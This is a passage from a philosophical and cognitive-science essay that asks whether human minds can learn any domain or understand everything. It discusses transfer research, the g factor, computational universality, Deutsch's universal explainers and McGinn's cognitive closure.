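2. Over the next year or so she learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Here she can rely on a core system that keeps track of up to three or four separate objects.
3. At about three and a half, she notices that the next word in the list always goes with one more object. Now she can use the whole list.

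Carey calls this bootstrapping. The child first learns symbols only by their relations to one another, and gives them meaning later. She thinks scientists form new concepts in the same way. Her account also fits the physics students who could use the formula for converting times but mistook one of its terms for the travel time of light. They had learned how the symbols relate to one another, but not yet what they all mean.

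Fodor denied that anyone can learn a fundamentally new concept. On his view, learning means testing hypotheses, and a child can't test whether the next number word means "one more" unless she can already think "one more". Carey replies that the child already has some of the parts, but not a system that combines them into a list of exact numbers. But in 2012 Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found that many children who can count out the right number of objects still don't know that adding one object takes you to the next number word. The third step may therefore be slower and more piecemeal than Carey suggests.

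### New work for old circuits

Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently most people could not read, so humans can't have evolved a brain circuit for it. Yet the same small region on the underside of the left hemisphere responds to written words in nearly all readers, whether they read Chinese or French. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains this by what he calls neuronal recycling, in which learning to read repurposes a region that already helped to recognise shapes.

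In 2010 Dehaene and his colleagues reported brain scans of 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. The better someone read, the more strongly the region responded to writing and the less it responded to faces, though the drop for faces was small. It was as if the two were competing for space. Children's habit of confusing b with d also suggests that reading uses a system for recognizing objects. Treating an object and its mirror image as the same thing is useful for most purposes, but readers have to unlearn this for letters.

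Dehaene gives a similar account of arithmetic, which he traces to a brain region that handles approximate quantities. In 2016 he and Marie Amalric scanned fifteen professional mathematicians and fifteen other academics as the participants judged whether statements were true. In the mathematicians, advanced mathematics, including geometry and topology, activated areas that also respond to simple numbers and lie mostly outside the language areas. General relativity requires similar mathematics.

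We can't tell from these scans what a region did before anyone could read or calculate. In people blind from birth, the reading region responds to Braille, so its original function may not have been strictly visual. But if Dehaene is broadly right, people can learn relativity without a dedicated circuit, because school can put older circuits to a new use. How far that can go depends on what the older circuits can do.

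### The g factor

Another line of research studies differences between people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolboys who did well in classics also tended to do well in French, mathematics and telling musical notes apart. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests. The g factor (g for "general") is the single score that best summarises a person's results on such a set.

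How much it covers depends on the correlations between the tests, which would be 0 if the results had nothing to do with one another and 1 if they matched perfectly. Suppose there are ten tests, and every two of them correlate at 0.4. The best single summary then covers

(1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10 = 46 per cent

of the variance. Real sets of tests typically give 40 to 50 per cent, so about half the variation has to do with particular tests or groups of tests.

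The g factor gives some support to the assumption that whatever made Aristotle good at logic and biology would also have made him good at physics, but it doesn't make this certain. Suppose that talent for his own subjects and talent for physics correlate at 0.5, that both follow a bell curve, and that he was three standard deviations above average in the first. His expected talent for physics would then be 1.5 standard deviations above average. If mastering relativity takes two, as in the earlier example, his chance of having enough talent is about 28 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for an infant picked at random. With a correlation of 0.7, his chance rises to 56 per cent.

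A g factor does not prove that the mind contains a single general mechanism. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed this in 1916 with a model that has no such mechanism. If a mind has a thousand small, independent processes and each test draws on 400 of them at random, two tests will share about 160 processes, so their results will correlate at 160/400, or 0.4. Ten such tests yield a g factor that covers 46 per cent of the variance, as before, even though none of the processes is general. In 2006 Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed that separate abilities can also produce a g factor if they help one another grow, as reading helps a child learn history.

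A general learning mechanism could also exist without contributing to g. If everyone's were equally good, it would not affect who scores higher, just as identical cars all need their engines but the engines explain none of the differences in their lap times. The argument about Aristotle depends first on what human infants have in common, which g can't measure. Definitions of AGI that borrow from intelligence tests have the same problem.

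### How little carries over

If learning one subject strengthens a general ability, it should help with other subjects. Schools used to defend teaching Latin on these grounds. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested the idea with exercises that resembled schoolwork. Participants practised marking certain words on printed pages, such as verbs or words containing both e and s. Before and after this practice, they took tests with other kinds of words.

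In Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, one participant spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs. His time fell by 30 per cent and his errors by half. When he marked other parts of speech, his time fell by only 3 per cent and his errors rose from 15 to 50. After practice with the letters e and s, accuracy improved most clearly on letter pairs that included one of them. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the tasks share particular elements. They had few participants and called their experiments rough, but later research has mostly supported their findings.

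People often miss a useful similarity even when they have just read about it. Psychologists have studied this with a problem devised by Karl Duncker, in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

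In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave some students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive at the same time by different roads. Of the students who read this story and were told it might help, 76 per cent solved the tumour problem, compared with 8 per cent of those given no story.

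In a later experiment, students memorised this story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a memory test. Of the students then told that one of the stories might give them a hint, 11 out of 12 solved the tumour problem. Of those not told, 3 out of 15 did, and probably only one of them had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well. When students had only the one story to memorise, about 40 per cent found the solution without a hint. According to Pedone (2001), across Gick and Holyoak's experiments about 10 per cent of people solved the problem without a story, about 30 per cent with one, and another 50 per cent after a hint.

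So the students could apply the analogy but seldom thought of it. Physics teachers routinely give such hints, for instance by saying that a lift accelerating through empty space is like a lift standing on Earth. Einstein had to notice that for himself. The experiments are therefore consistent with relativity being much easier to learn than to discover.

Far transfer is an improvement in one domain caused by training in a quite different one. Many people still hope for it from chess or music lessons, which they think might make children cleverer in general. Chess masters and expert musicians are, on average, more intelligent than other people, but this may be because intelligent people are more likely to become experts. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled the results of many studies of chess lessons, music lessons and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information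 in mind while using it. The training had small to moderate benefits for other abilities, but the benefits were smaller in better experiments.

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined meta-analyses of this kind into a larger one, which also covered video games. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks. But far transfer was zero once they compared the trainees with people who had done some other activity, and corrected for journals' preference for positive results. This held for every kind of training and every age group. They explain that single studies so often looked promising because the typical group had only about 20 people, while detecting an effect of realistic size would take about 175.

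Other results by members of this team fit the same pattern. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) found almost no far transfer in 50 studies of a commercial memory-training program. *Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet) found that improvement on other memory tasks was proportional to how closely those tasks resembled the training, much as Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted.

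Whether music training helps is still disputed. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann, in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed data from a later study by Sala and Gobet and found a benefit of 0.23 standard deviations. They argue that the original analysis wrongly left out some results from music students.

Ordinary schooling seems a bigger exception, since each extra year raises IQ. But a school year involves hundreds of hours of work in many subjects, whereas a memory-training course may take twenty hours. Pupils also practise much of what the tests require, such as following written instructions and reasoning about made-up cases, so some of the gain may be ordinary transfer between similar tasks.

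### Which claim does Aristotle need?

Skill in one domain mostly does not carry over to unrelated domains, but one person can plainly learn many unrelated domains, each from the beginning. These results are therefore not proof that there is no general ability to learn, though people sometimes take them that way. An ordinary ten-year-old can read, multiply, swim and play draughts, even though learning to multiply did not teach her to swim.

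Thorndike and Woodworth's results illustrate both claims on a small scale. Practice with verbs helped their participants little with other words, but they improved readily with almost any kind of word they practised.

The argument about Aristotle depends only on the second claim. An infant adopted in 1900 has no skills to carry over. He learns algebra and mechanics by studying each directly, and his teachers do not expect his Latin to help. The assumption that he would have been good at physics is about how well he learns, so it does not require far transfer from skills he already has. Sala and colleagues likewise attribute excellence in several fields to taking in and processing information better and faster than others. An Aristotle who arrived at fifty would be worse off, because his skill in logic would help him little with algebra.

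The infant does need some near transfer, because he has to apply what he learned about trains to volcanoes, but good teaching can help with that.

The second claim fits nearly all the accounts of the mind above. Fodor's central system could learn many domains, and so could a collection of older systems that people put to new uses through language, school and notation. The argument would fail only if the mind consisted entirely of isolated mechanisms, each limited to a problem our ancestors faced. Pauli learned relativity, which nobody with such a mind could have done.

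## Does computational universality show that people can understand anything?

Pauli's success shows that a human mind can learn at least one domain it did not evolve for. Some philosophers and physicists, Aristotle among the first, go much further and think that people can understand anything.

In *De Anima*, Aristotle assumes that we can think about everything, and infers from this what the mind must be like. He compares it with the senses. The eye can see every colour only because the water in it has none. Since the mind can think about everything, it can have no character of its own except the capacity to think. He concludes that it can't be mixed with the body, because it would then be warm or cold, or have an organ, as sight does. *How Aristotle Changes Anaxagoras's Mind* interprets the chapter as an attempt to fit the doctrines of Anaxagoras, an earlier philosopher, into Aristotle's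 own psychology.

The argument assumes that we can think about everything, so it gives no reason to believe that we can. We think with an organ, the brain, which has a definite structure that evolution gave it. By Aristotle's reasoning, that structure should get in the way of some thoughts, which suggests that we can't think about everything.

René Descartes made a similar claim in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), in a passage that *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge* reproduces. He asked how one could tell a person from a machine built to resemble one. The machine might do many things better than we do, he wrote, but it would fail at others, because reason is "an universal instrument" while a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He concluded that no machine could in practice have enough organs to act sensibly in every situation.

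In 1936, Alan Turing showed that a single arrangement of parts can carry out any calculation that other arrangements can, which Descartes had no way of knowing. Some people now argue that because machines can be universal in this way, the human mind is universal too.

### The pencil-and-paper argument

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing set out to describe that person's work exactly. His imaginary machine has a strip of paper divided into squares, with one symbol in each. It reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which rules apply next. Turing proved that one such machine, the universal Turing machine, can simulate any other if someone writes that machine's table of rules on its strip. Any system that can likewise simulate every Turing machine, given unlimited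 time and memory, is Turing-complete.

The argument from this to human understanding has four steps.

1. A person with pencil and paper can follow the rules of any Turing machine.
2. A Turing machine can simulate every physical process, including whatever happens in a mind when it understands something.
3. So a person can simulate any mind that understands something.
4. So a person can understand whatever any mind can understand.

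(Hassabis also appealed to Turing machines when he defended human generality against LeCun.)

The first step is nearly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) quotes Turing's 1948 remark that a strictly disciplined man with writing materials is "in effect a universal machine". Very little discipline is enough, as a system called Rule 110 shows. You start with a row of 0s and 1s and write a new row underneath. Each new digit is 0 if the digit above it and that digit's two neighbours are 000, 100 or 111, and 1 otherwise. The row 0001, with only 0s beyond its ends, leads to 0011, then 0111, then 1101. Matthew Cook proved that this system is Turing-complete, so with a suitable first row and enough paper, a patient child could carry out any computation.

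According to *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), computational universality requires unbounded memory, a way to store data and instructions, and the ability to act on those instructions. People can follow any instructions they can memorise, so they match a universal computer until they run out of memory, "which is usually pretty quickly". Writing things down on paper delays this, but people also have limited time.

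A person who carries out one operation a second, sixteen hours a day, for fifty years will complete about a billion operations. A laptop does as many in less than a second. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match what a human brain does. If so, simulating one second of Pauli's thinking by hand would take almost a million such working lives. If all eight billion people alive shared the work and never slept, they would need about 35 hours, even if passing on their results took no time.

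The argument is about what people can do in principle, so these numbers don't refute it. But they show that it explains little about how people actually learn physics. Pauli mastered relativity within a few years, which is too short a time for him to have done it by simulating Einstein.

### Can a Turing machine simulate everything?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against citing the Church–Turing thesis in support of the second step, as people often do. The thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed independently, is that a Turing machine can do any calculation a person can do by following exact rules. It is about human calculation, and the arguments for it do not support any claim about physics.

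In 1985 the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed that universal computers can simulate any physical system. Deutsch meant perfect simulation, and he acknowledged that a Turing machine cannot achieve this for classical physics, because it works in separate steps while quantities such as position vary continuously. He therefore described a universal quantum computer, which he said could perfectly simulate every finite physical system.

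*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, an online discussion of his views, quotes Deutsch's later remark that the universality of computation remained a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1985 paper made the claim about the quantum computer "without proof". The encyclopedia treats even the weaker thesis that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy as an open question. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found waves that start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can compute, but nobody knows whether such waves are physically possible.

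The argument about understanding requires only that a Turing machine can simulate minds, not all of physics. The physicist Roger Penrose denies even this, and *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) summarises his argument. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can recognise these truths and that no algorithm can do the same. The usual reply is that a mathematician can do this only if she knows the rules are consistent, and she might not know that about the rules that describe her own thinking. So the second step is plausible for minds, although nobody has proved it.

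The third step has a gap. To simulate an alien physicist, a person would need a complete description of the alien's brain, and Turing's work doesn't explain how to get one. Following someone else's instructions is different from finding them, much as learning relativity is different from discovering it.

### The man in the Chinese room

The last step is the weakest. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined that he was locked in a room while people outside passed him questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. A rule book in English told him which symbols to send back, based only on the symbols' shapes. The rules were so good that the people outside thought a native speaker was answering. Searle argued that he would still not understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same rules as a program would not understand it either.

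Many of Searle's critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the man, the rule book and the paper together understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. Some critics then say his head would contain a second mind, which knows Chinese although he does not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the story misleads people because they imagine a man with a few slips of paper and forget how enormous the program would have to be, and the sums above support him on the size.

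The outcome of this debate doesn't affect the pencil-and-paper argument, because both sides can agree that the man himself understands no Chinese. Suppose we replace the rule book with a complete description of Pauli's brain in 1921. After an absurdly long time, a clerk who followed it would produce correct answers to unfamiliar problems in general relativity. There might even be a simulated Pauli who understood them, but the clerk would know no more about gravity than before.

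People can follow any Turing machine's rules because doing so takes no understanding, so their ability to follow them is no evidence that they can understand everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, as a condition for the kind of method that the Church–Turing thesis is about, that it demands "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". Turing described the problems that his electronic computer would solve as ones that clerks could solve "working to fixed rules, and without understanding". One could probably train a chimpanzee to apply Rule 110, which only requires matching three marks with one, and with enough paper the chimpanzee would be Turing-complete too.

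### Are minds universal in some stronger sense?

In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, the cognitive scientists Rule and Piantadosi (2025) agree that the ability to follow rules mechanically is not very interesting. They claim that the mind itself is Turing-complete, meaning that there is no theoretical limit on the computations it can build, run and analyse as part of its own thinking. If concepts are computations, people could in principle have any concept. They use this against Fodor, who denied that anyone can learn a fundamentally new concept. On their view, Fodor was wrong to assume that a new concept would have to extend what the mind can express, because the mind can already express any computation.

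Rule and Piantadosi cite as part of their evidence that people master programming languages and other Turing-complete systems and can reason about how these behave. They think this would be provably impossible if people weren't Turing-complete themselves. That doesn't seem to follow, because a device with a small, fixed memory can run a short program in any programming language, and students likewise reason about short programs. Nobody can reason successfully about all programs, since no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The evidence fits a mind with a large but limited range just as well.

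Their account of how limited minds get round their limits is more convincing. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't form a thought that requires six. If it first learns two groups of three symbols and names each group, it can form the thought by combining the two names. Psychologists call this chunking. Physics students do it when they learn to treat 1/√(1 − v²/c²) as a single quantity, γ, which shortens the formula for converting times from t′ = (t − vx/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²) to t′ = γ(t − vx/c²).

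A small working memory therefore does not by itself limit what someone can understand. But chunking works only if a subject breaks into pieces small enough to learn, and nobody has shown that every subject does.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch develops a separate argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and his essay "Creative Blocks" (2012). He thinks people are universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand any explanation there is. People share Turing-completeness with ordinary computers, but in the abridged version of the essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he says people are special because they can create new explanations by conjecture and criticism.

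This idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. The editor's introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) summarises it as the view that scientific theories are "bold conjectures", which people test against evidence but don't derive from it. A good explanation is also hard to change without spoiling it. In a Greek myth that Deutsch discusses, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. You could substitute another god with another grievance and explain winter just as well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, allows no such substitution. It also implies that Australia has summer when Greece has winter, whereas Demeter's grief should make the whole world cold at once.

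To explain how an evolved animal could have an unlimited ability, Deutsch points to what he calls the jump to universality, in which a small improvement with a limited purpose removes a limit altogether. Roman numerals, for example, need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits whose value depends on their place can represent every whole number, including those nobody had a use for when the system was new. Deutsch thinks something similar happened when our ancestors became able to explain things. He thinks apes did not make the jump, and cites the psychologist Richard Byrne's research on gorillas as evidence that apes learn useful behaviours from one another without understanding what the behaviours are for.

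The comparison makes the jump believable but doesn't show that it happened. One can prove that ten digits are enough to write every whole number, because there is a rule for writing the next one. Nobody has a comparable definition of "every explanation". Deutsch is also claiming an exact property for an ability that he says nobody can yet describe. In the same essay, he writes that "no brain on Earth is yet close to knowing what brains do" to achieve their unique abilities.

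It also matters what "can create" means. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* argued that creativity is just search, since a program could generate hypotheses at random and check them against the data. Another replied that testing every possibility is unworkable. A program that prints every possible text in order would eventually print every explanation that fits into words, so in a very weak sense it can create them all. But there are about 10¹⁴³ texts of only 100 characters, even without punctuation. Universality is only useful if people can find good explanations in a reasonable time, and a mind could fail at that even if it could create every explanation in principle.

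### Is a limit on understanding a belief in magic?

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch replies that if our brains are merely too slow or have too little memory, we can add more of both, as people have done for centuries with pencil and paper and now do with computers. If the obstacle is of another kind, Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that the world is inexplicable, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. He argues that a realm only superhumans can understand might contain anything, so if we accept one, we had no reason to give up myths like that of Persephone.

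Believing that some things are beyond human understanding doesn't commit anyone to the supernatural. Something can obey natural laws and be explicable to another kind of mind but not to ours. Colin McGinn and Noam Chomsky, who both think human understanding has limits, suppose this. But Deutsch is right that "it is beyond us" is a bad explanation of any particular failure, because it would fit every failure equally well. An astronomer who had said it about Mercury's orbit in 1880 would have been wrong, and would have had no reason to keep looking. This is a good reason not to give up on a problem, but it isn't evidence that people can solve every problem.

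The science writer John Horgan replied to Deutsch in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* He thinks Rees's view is more scientific because natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But selection didn't design us to understand relativity either, and physicists have learned it, including its description of black holes. Our evolutionary origins make it likely that our understanding has limits, but we can't infer from them where those limits are.

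Horgan's other example is quantum mechanics, which physicists accept because it predicts experiments extremely well, not because it makes sense to them. Deutsch says it makes perfect sense if there are many universes, in which a particle takes every path open to it. Horgan answers that hardly any other physicist finds this compelling, and asks whether something that convinces almost nobody counts as an explanation. He exaggerates Deutsch's isolation, since about 15 per cent of the researchers who answered a survey published by *Nature* in 2025 favoured many worlds. But no interpretation had a majority, a century after physicists developed the theory. This could mean that the problem is beyond human understanding, or only that physicists haven't solved it yet. Mercury's orbit had been a puzzle for 56 years when Einstein explained it, and a year earlier nobody could have known whether people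 were capable of solving it.

Deutsch attributes universality to every person, not only to the best physicists. The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast challenged this by citing a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans had such low literacy that they couldn't perform tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. On Deutsch's theory, the difference between them and Deutsch has to come from what they have learned and what interests them, or from brain damage. The survey can't refute this, because it measured what people had learned, not what they could have learned. But the theory needs evidence that such people would succeed with the right help, and the results of physics teaching are mixed. After two extra hours on simultaneity, half of a class of strong students still couldn't answer the volcano question.

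### How far a pencil can take you

Deutsch's answer about memory and speed is right in many cases. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length, because it might have to remember any number of open brackets. People who try this in their heads soon lose count, but they can solve the problem by keeping a tally with a pencil.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that computational universality shows people can understand everything. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he points out that simpler kinds of computer can't recognise some patterns that more complex kinds can. He argues that people in practice belong to a more restricted class than Turing machines, so they will fail to understand some explanations from a superintelligent system, even if they could follow them given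 infinite time.

But a person still has to take in what is on the paper. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, for fifty years will get through about 4.4 billion words. If an explanation were longer than that and had no useful summary, nobody could read it to the end. Mathematics already has a mild version of this problem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring countries must differ, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Mathematicians understand why checking those cases is enough. It is harder to say whether anyone understands why four colours are enough, because the computer added speed and memory but nobody held the detailed checking in their head.

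Future technology might put the extra memory inside the head, and a person with a much larger memory might grasp what Appel and Haken's computer did. The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast doubted that anyone could expand a brain's memory and speed so easily. Doing so would show what people could turn themselves into, but the argument about Aristotle is about what an infant can learn with the brain he was born with, schooling and a pencil.

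### Would we notice a gap?

If some explanations were beyond us, we might never notice. In *De Anima*, for example, Aristotle argues that no sense is missing in a normal animal. He reasons that touch perceives whatever is in contact with us, and that everything else reaches us through air or water, which are also the materials of the other sense organs. He concludes that the five senses are complete unless there is a fifth element, or some property that the four known elements lack.

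He was wrong, and he could not have learned this from anything he could see or touch. Sharks sense electric fields and bees see ultraviolet light, and people discovered both abilities through experiments. No human knows what an electric field feels like to a shark, but biologists can explain how the shark detects it. This supports Deutsch, since people used reason to find and explain what their senses had missed.

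A gap in reason would be harder to detect, because we have no other faculty to check it with. Another kind of mind might reveal one. Suppose a machine kept making correct predictions from a theory that people could not grasp after decades of teaching, even with every summary and computer they wanted. Most people would take this as evidence of a limit. But according to the physicist Barnum's (2012) review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch holds that if we fail to solve a problem, it is because we failed to acquire the necessary knowledge. Deutsch could say the same about the machine's theory, however long people had tried to learn it. By Popper's standards this is a weakness, because no evidence can test a claim that is compatible with every failure.

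## Could there be truths that no human can grasp?

Deutsch thinks people can understand every explanation there is, but the linguist Noam Chomsky and several philosophers think some truths are permanently beyond us. The philosopher Colin McGinn's term for this condition is cognitive closure. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind closed to a property of the world, or to a theory, if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property or theory.

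Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, set out three conditions that an obstacle must meet under this definition. First, it has to be in the mind. Our inability to observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because an alien in our position would see no further, however clever it was. Second, the obstacle has to exist in principle, which rules out a lack of time or money. Third, it has to block the truth completely. By this definition, relativity was not closed to humans in 350 BC, although everyone then alive was ignorant of it.

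### Why a mind might have limits

Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't. Heredity, for example, was a problem even when nobody had any idea how it worked. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, compares this distinction with Chomsky's theory of language. Chomsky thinks that children learn to speak easily because they are born prepared for a certain kind of grammar, and that the same preparation would stop them from picking up a language with a very different grammar. He supposes that we do science with a similar "science-forming faculty", which makes some theories available to us and puts others out of reach.

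The comparison with language also suggests a way around such limits. Adults who could never absorb an alien grammar the way a child picks up a language might still work it out slowly on paper, as linguists do with codes and dead scripts.

Fodor made a more general argument. He pointed out that every mind has some structure, since things without any, such as bricks, don't learn. He couldn't see how that structure could fail to restrict what the mind can believe, and concluded that there are "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Vlerick objects that a limit on how we think need not limit what we can think about. Suppose one creature locates a point on a map by two coordinates, and another by zooming in on smaller and smaller squares. Each may be unable to think in the other's way, but both can find the point.

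So Fodor's conclusion doesn't follow, though it could still be true, because two ways of thinking are not always equivalent. A creature that could think only of whole numbers and fractions could approximate the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 as closely as it liked, but it could never state the exact length, √2.

Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), considers people whose mental age stays at nine. They can't understand general relativity, but it would be true even if everyone were like them. There could also be beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds these people's, and who know truths we could never learn. Those truths would hold even if no such beings existed. Nagel argues that the world doesn't depend on our concepts for its existence, so we have no guarantee that our concepts can cover all of it. This makes it possible that some truths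 are beyond human understanding, but it doesn't help us judge how likely that is.

### From rats to people

Chomsky likes to illustrate closure with rats. A rat can learn its way through many kinds of maze, but not one where it has to turn right at every prime-numbered fork (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th, 11th and so on). This suggests, by analogy, that there may be truths humans can't grasp.

1. Rats can't grasp prime numbers, however long anyone trains them.
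2. The reason is that evolution gave them brains that suit some tasks and not others.
3. Evolution produced human brains too.
4. So there are probably truths that humans can't grasp.

Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, compares this to an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who inferred that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they get light from the Sun and have moons. Arguments like this can make an idea worth taking seriously without making it probable, and Demircioglu defends only the claim that human cognitive closure is possible. The strength of an argument from analogy depends on whether the similarity is relevant. For example, having the same colour cover as a good book doesn't make another book worth reading. A shared origin in evolution does seem relevant to mental limits,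 but there could be an equally relevant difference.

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of a book by McGinn, Dennett (1991) pointed out that a monkey is not baffled by electrons, because "it can't understand the questions". In an essay for The Conversation, the philosopher Maarten Boudry applies this to a dog, which will never find out whether there is a largest prime number but will never wonder about it either. People did wonder, and Euclid proved that there isn't one. Dennett challenged McGinn to name a creature that definitely understands some question but definitely can't understand the answer.

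The philosopher Uriah Kriegel went further in 2003. He argued that understanding a question always involves understanding its possible answers, so if we can state a problem, we must also be able to state its solution. This seems too strong. Astronomers in 1860 understood the puzzle of Mercury's orbit but lacked the concepts to state the answer, which is that the Sun curves spacetime. Kriegel could reply that they were able to learn those concepts. That is true, but their understanding of the question wasn't enough to show it.

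Dennett also argued from our ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences, asking why these wouldn't include the ones that best express the solution to a mystery. He later imagined a library of all possible books, one of which must be the best account of consciousness in under five hundred pages of short English sentences. But the best account of that kind might still be bad. And an unlimited number of sentences need not include the one we need, just as the even numbers are unlimited but include no odd ones.

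Demircioglu replies to both critics by separating two kinds of closure. In a cartoon Dennett described, a hippopotamus remarks that it keeps thinking it's Tuesday. No real hippopotamus could think this, presumably because it has no language to name the days. Demircioglu calls closure linguistic when grasping something requires understanding questions about it. But animals also have limits unrelated to questions. Dennett himself accepted that a chimpanzee may easily grasp things that a dog can't. Since neither animal can put a question into words, the dog must lack something else. Humans could have non-linguistic limits too, and the ability to ask questions would not remove them.

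With this reply, the analogy still supports the claim that closure is possible. But the reply doesn't include the example Dennett asked for, and Demircioglu acknowledges that it is unclear which kind of closure McGinn has in mind.

Dennett's monkey may support the view that some truths are beyond us. If we are like the monkey, those truths don't baffle us, because we never ask about them. McGinn, in *Interrogative Closure*, accepts that people may lack the concepts for some questions. Dennett's objection is therefore strongest against closure on familiar puzzles such as consciousness or free will, and much weaker against closure in general. Boudry replies that nothing can be said about questions nobody can ask, and that it is arrogant to presume that some will stay unasked. But we can believe that undiscovered species of beetle exist without being able to describe any of them.

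### McGinn's hidden property

McGinn thinks one truth we cannot grasp is how the brain produces conscious experience. He assumes that nothing supernatural is involved and that some ordinary property of the brain, which he calls P, explains it. But he argues that we have no way to arrive at the concept of P.

1. By introspection, we learn what our experiences are like, but not how they depend on the brain.
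2. By observing the brain, we learn about things spread out in space, such as cells and their activity, and no property of that kind could explain experience.
3. Scientists can infer things that they don't observe, such as molecules. But they infer only what they need to explain their observations, and physical observations never require anything beyond physical explanations. So this won't lead them to P either.
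4. We have no other way of forming concepts about the brain and consciousness.

McGinn adds that greater intelligence would not help our descendants if they still formed their concepts in these ways. Fodor, reviewing McGinn in the London Review of Books (*Too hard for our kind of mind*), contrasted not being smart enough with being "smart in the wrong way". McGinn leaves open whether some very different mind could solve the problem. Such a mind might have to think about brains as we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection.

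The third step is doubtful because it treats observations of the brain and reports of experience as separate evidence. Researchers routinely collect them together, for instance by scanning people's brains while asking what they see, and could introduce a new concept to explain why the two are correlated. McGinn might reply that they would still need a source for this concept. But physicists developed the concept of curved spacetime, which nobody had observed and which is not just a larger or smaller version of something familiar.

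The second step depends on what we can imagine. McGinn asks his readers to think of a perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. He also suggests that we may be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. This comparison doesn't suit his argument, because some five-year-olds grow up to understand relativity.

*On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* sets out the premises of his separate argument about bats. To understand a theory, one has to grasp every concept in it. A theory of how a bat's brain produces its experience of echolocation would contain the concept of that experience. Only a creature that can have the experience can grasp the concept. Humans can't have the experience, so we could not understand the theory.

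The case of the mathematician Nicholas Saunderson tests the first premise. He lost his sight in infancy, but as a professor at Cambridge in the early eighteenth century he lectured on Newton's optics. He did not know what red looks like, yet he understood a good deal about light. McGinn could answer that understanding optics doesn't require knowing what red looks like, whereas understanding a theory of experience requires having the experience. So Saunderson's case doesn't refute the bat argument, but it suggests that someone could understand much of such a theory while missing part of it.

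### Understanding what one cannot picture

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing two meanings of "understand". People can be unable to find the true theory of something, which Vlerick and Boudry call representational closure, or unable to make intuitive sense of the true theory, which they call psychological closure. Neither implies the other. Someone can perfectly grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, although it is false. And scientists might find a true theory of consciousness that leaves everyone as puzzled as before.

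The accusation is fair where McGinn relies on our bafflement, as in his second step, but less fair to his third, which is about where a new concept could come from. He had also thought that if God handed us P "on a plate", we would no longer find the link mysterious.

Mathematicians have long reasoned about things they can't picture. Descartes observed that he could not clearly picture a figure with a thousand sides, but understood it as well as he understood a triangle. We can calculate that its angles add up to (1,000 − 2) × 180 = 179,640 degrees, though no mental image is sharp enough to show this.

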